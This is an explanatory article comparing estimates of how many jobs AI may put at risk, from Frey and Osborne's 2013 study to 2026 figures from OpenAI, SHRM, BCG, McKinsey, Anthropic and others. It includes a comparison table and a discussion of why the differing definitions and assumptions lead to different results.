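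OpenAI sorts whole occupations, as Frey and Osborne did, while SHRM surveys individual workers, as Arntz and colleagues did. This may partly explain why OpenAI's 18% is more than three times SHRM's 5.1%, although the two also differ in what they count as a barrier. Measuring individual jobs would not necessarily lower OpenAI's figure.

Frey and Osborne's 47% figure is still a common starting point for discussions of AI and jobs, as in Hurulle and Ekanayake's *Interpreting AI Exposure Estimates* (2026). Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could do, not what employers would choose to do. The growth in US jobs since 2013 therefore does not prove them wrong, but it does show that the share of jobs at high risk is a poor guide to total employment.

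Anthropic's economists point out that a well-known study found about a quarter of US jobs vulnerable to offshoring, but a decade later employment in most of those jobs had grown healthily. The government's job projections have usually had the direction right, but they have been little better than extending past trends. Even after the fact, economists disagree about how many jobs industrial robots eliminated.

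The occupations that seem most exposed have changed too. Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid work tends to be more exposed to LLMs, contrary to similar estimates for earlier machine learning. They also found that occupations with more routine manual work tend to be less exposed. A worker who chose a career in 2013 to avoid automation could easily have picked one that is now more exposed to AI.

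### Where the disagreements come from

The table puts the main estimates side by side. "Barriers" means legal or human reasons for keeping a worker.

| Estimate | What it counts | Threshold | Barriers or demand included? | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richmond (OpenAI), April 2026 | US jobs, by occupation | Exposure above a cutoff of 37.5% or 50% of working time | Both | Short term | 18% high-risk, 24% reorganizing |
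| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | US workers, by occupation | At least half of tasks exposed | Neither | None given | 19% |
| *Generative AI and jobs* (ILO), 2025 | Jobs worldwide, by occupation | Four levels of exposure | Neither | None given | 25%, with 3.3% at the top level |
| IMF, 2024 | Jobs in advanced economies, by occupation | Exposure above the median | Barriers, in part | None given | 60%, including 33% with low complementarity |
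| Anthropic, March 2026 | Share of an occupation's working time | None | Neither | Current use | 30% of workers at zero; no at-risk share |
| Manning and colleagues (Brookings), January 2026 | US workers, by occupation | Most exposed quarter and least adaptable quarter | Neither | None given | 4.2%, or 6.1 million |
| SHRM, June 2026 | US jobs, from workers' own answers | At least half of tasks already automated and no barrier | Barriers | Current automation | 5.1%, or 7.9 million |
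| Emerson and colleagues (BCG), April 2026 | US jobs that could go | More than 40% of the work automatable | Both | Four to five years or longer | 10% to 15% |
| Ramírez and colleagues (McKinsey), September 2026 | US workers who may need a new occupation | Falling demand for labor in the occupation | Demand | Ten years | 7%, or 11 million (6 to 16 million) |
| Goldman Sachs, April 2026 | Net effect on US jobs | None | Demand | Previous year | 16,000 fewer new jobs a month |
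| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | US jobs, by occupation | High probability of automation | Neither directly | A decade or two | 47% |
| Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016 | US jobs, from workers' own answers | High probability of automation | Neither directly | None given | 9% |

Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. Estimates of how many jobs in rich countries AI could substantially affect are much closer together. BCG estimates 43%, Eloundou and colleagues 46% to 49% (counting software in full), OpenAI 54% and the IMF 60%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI reused Eloundou and colleagues' task labels, and results based on those same labels ranged from 4% to 57% in the MIT study of exposure weights.

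BCG, McKinsey and OpenAI also define similar words differently, so all three estimates could be right. BCG expects AI to "reshape" 50% to 55% of US jobs within two to three years, including many where it changes daily tasks but not the basic role. McKinsey expects more than 70% of workers to need some "reinvention", because new tasks may take up more than 15% of their time. The 24% of jobs that OpenAI expects to "reorganize" are a narrower group, in which employment may fall.

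Some disagreements are about assumptions and would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. The clearest is over what employers do with the time AI saves when demand is limited and the work still needs a person. OpenAI expects employers may need fewer people. BCG thinks headcount may hold steady because workers would spend the time on more valuable tasks. For example, a marketing department that can produce campaigns in half the time could cut staff, or it could keep everyone and run better campaigns. Neither organization has shown which is more common.

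Another assumption is how fast employers will act. In McKinsey's model, the difference between 6 million and 16 million workers comes entirely from the pace of adoption and its effect on demand for labor. OpenAI's percentages do not depend on how fast employers act.

The estimates also use different evidence about AI. BCG includes autonomous driving, which OpenAI's exposure scores leave out, but assumes AI cannot automate open-ended reasoning. Emerson and colleagues accept that they would have to revisit their results if AI could consistently do open-ended work that requires judgment. METR's results suggest that this may happen first in software. BCG would then move software engineers from the amplified to the divergent group, where it expects a smaller number of senior engineers to produce much more. In OpenAI's framework, developers would stay in the growing group as long as demand stayed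 strong.

Employment data have not shown which estimate is the best guide. SHRM found that since November 2022, job postings have fallen by about 25% in the half of occupations with the lowest displacement risk, and by around 40% in the rest. Anthropic's economists found no significant rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, though they could only have detected a difference of about one percentage point or more. Chopard and colleagues reproduce an analysis by Eckhardt and Goldschlag that compared changes in unemployment using several exposure measures. Under the measures by Eloundou and colleagues and by Eisfeldt and colleagues, unemployment rose by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more among exposed workers, a significant difference. The other measures showed no significant difference.
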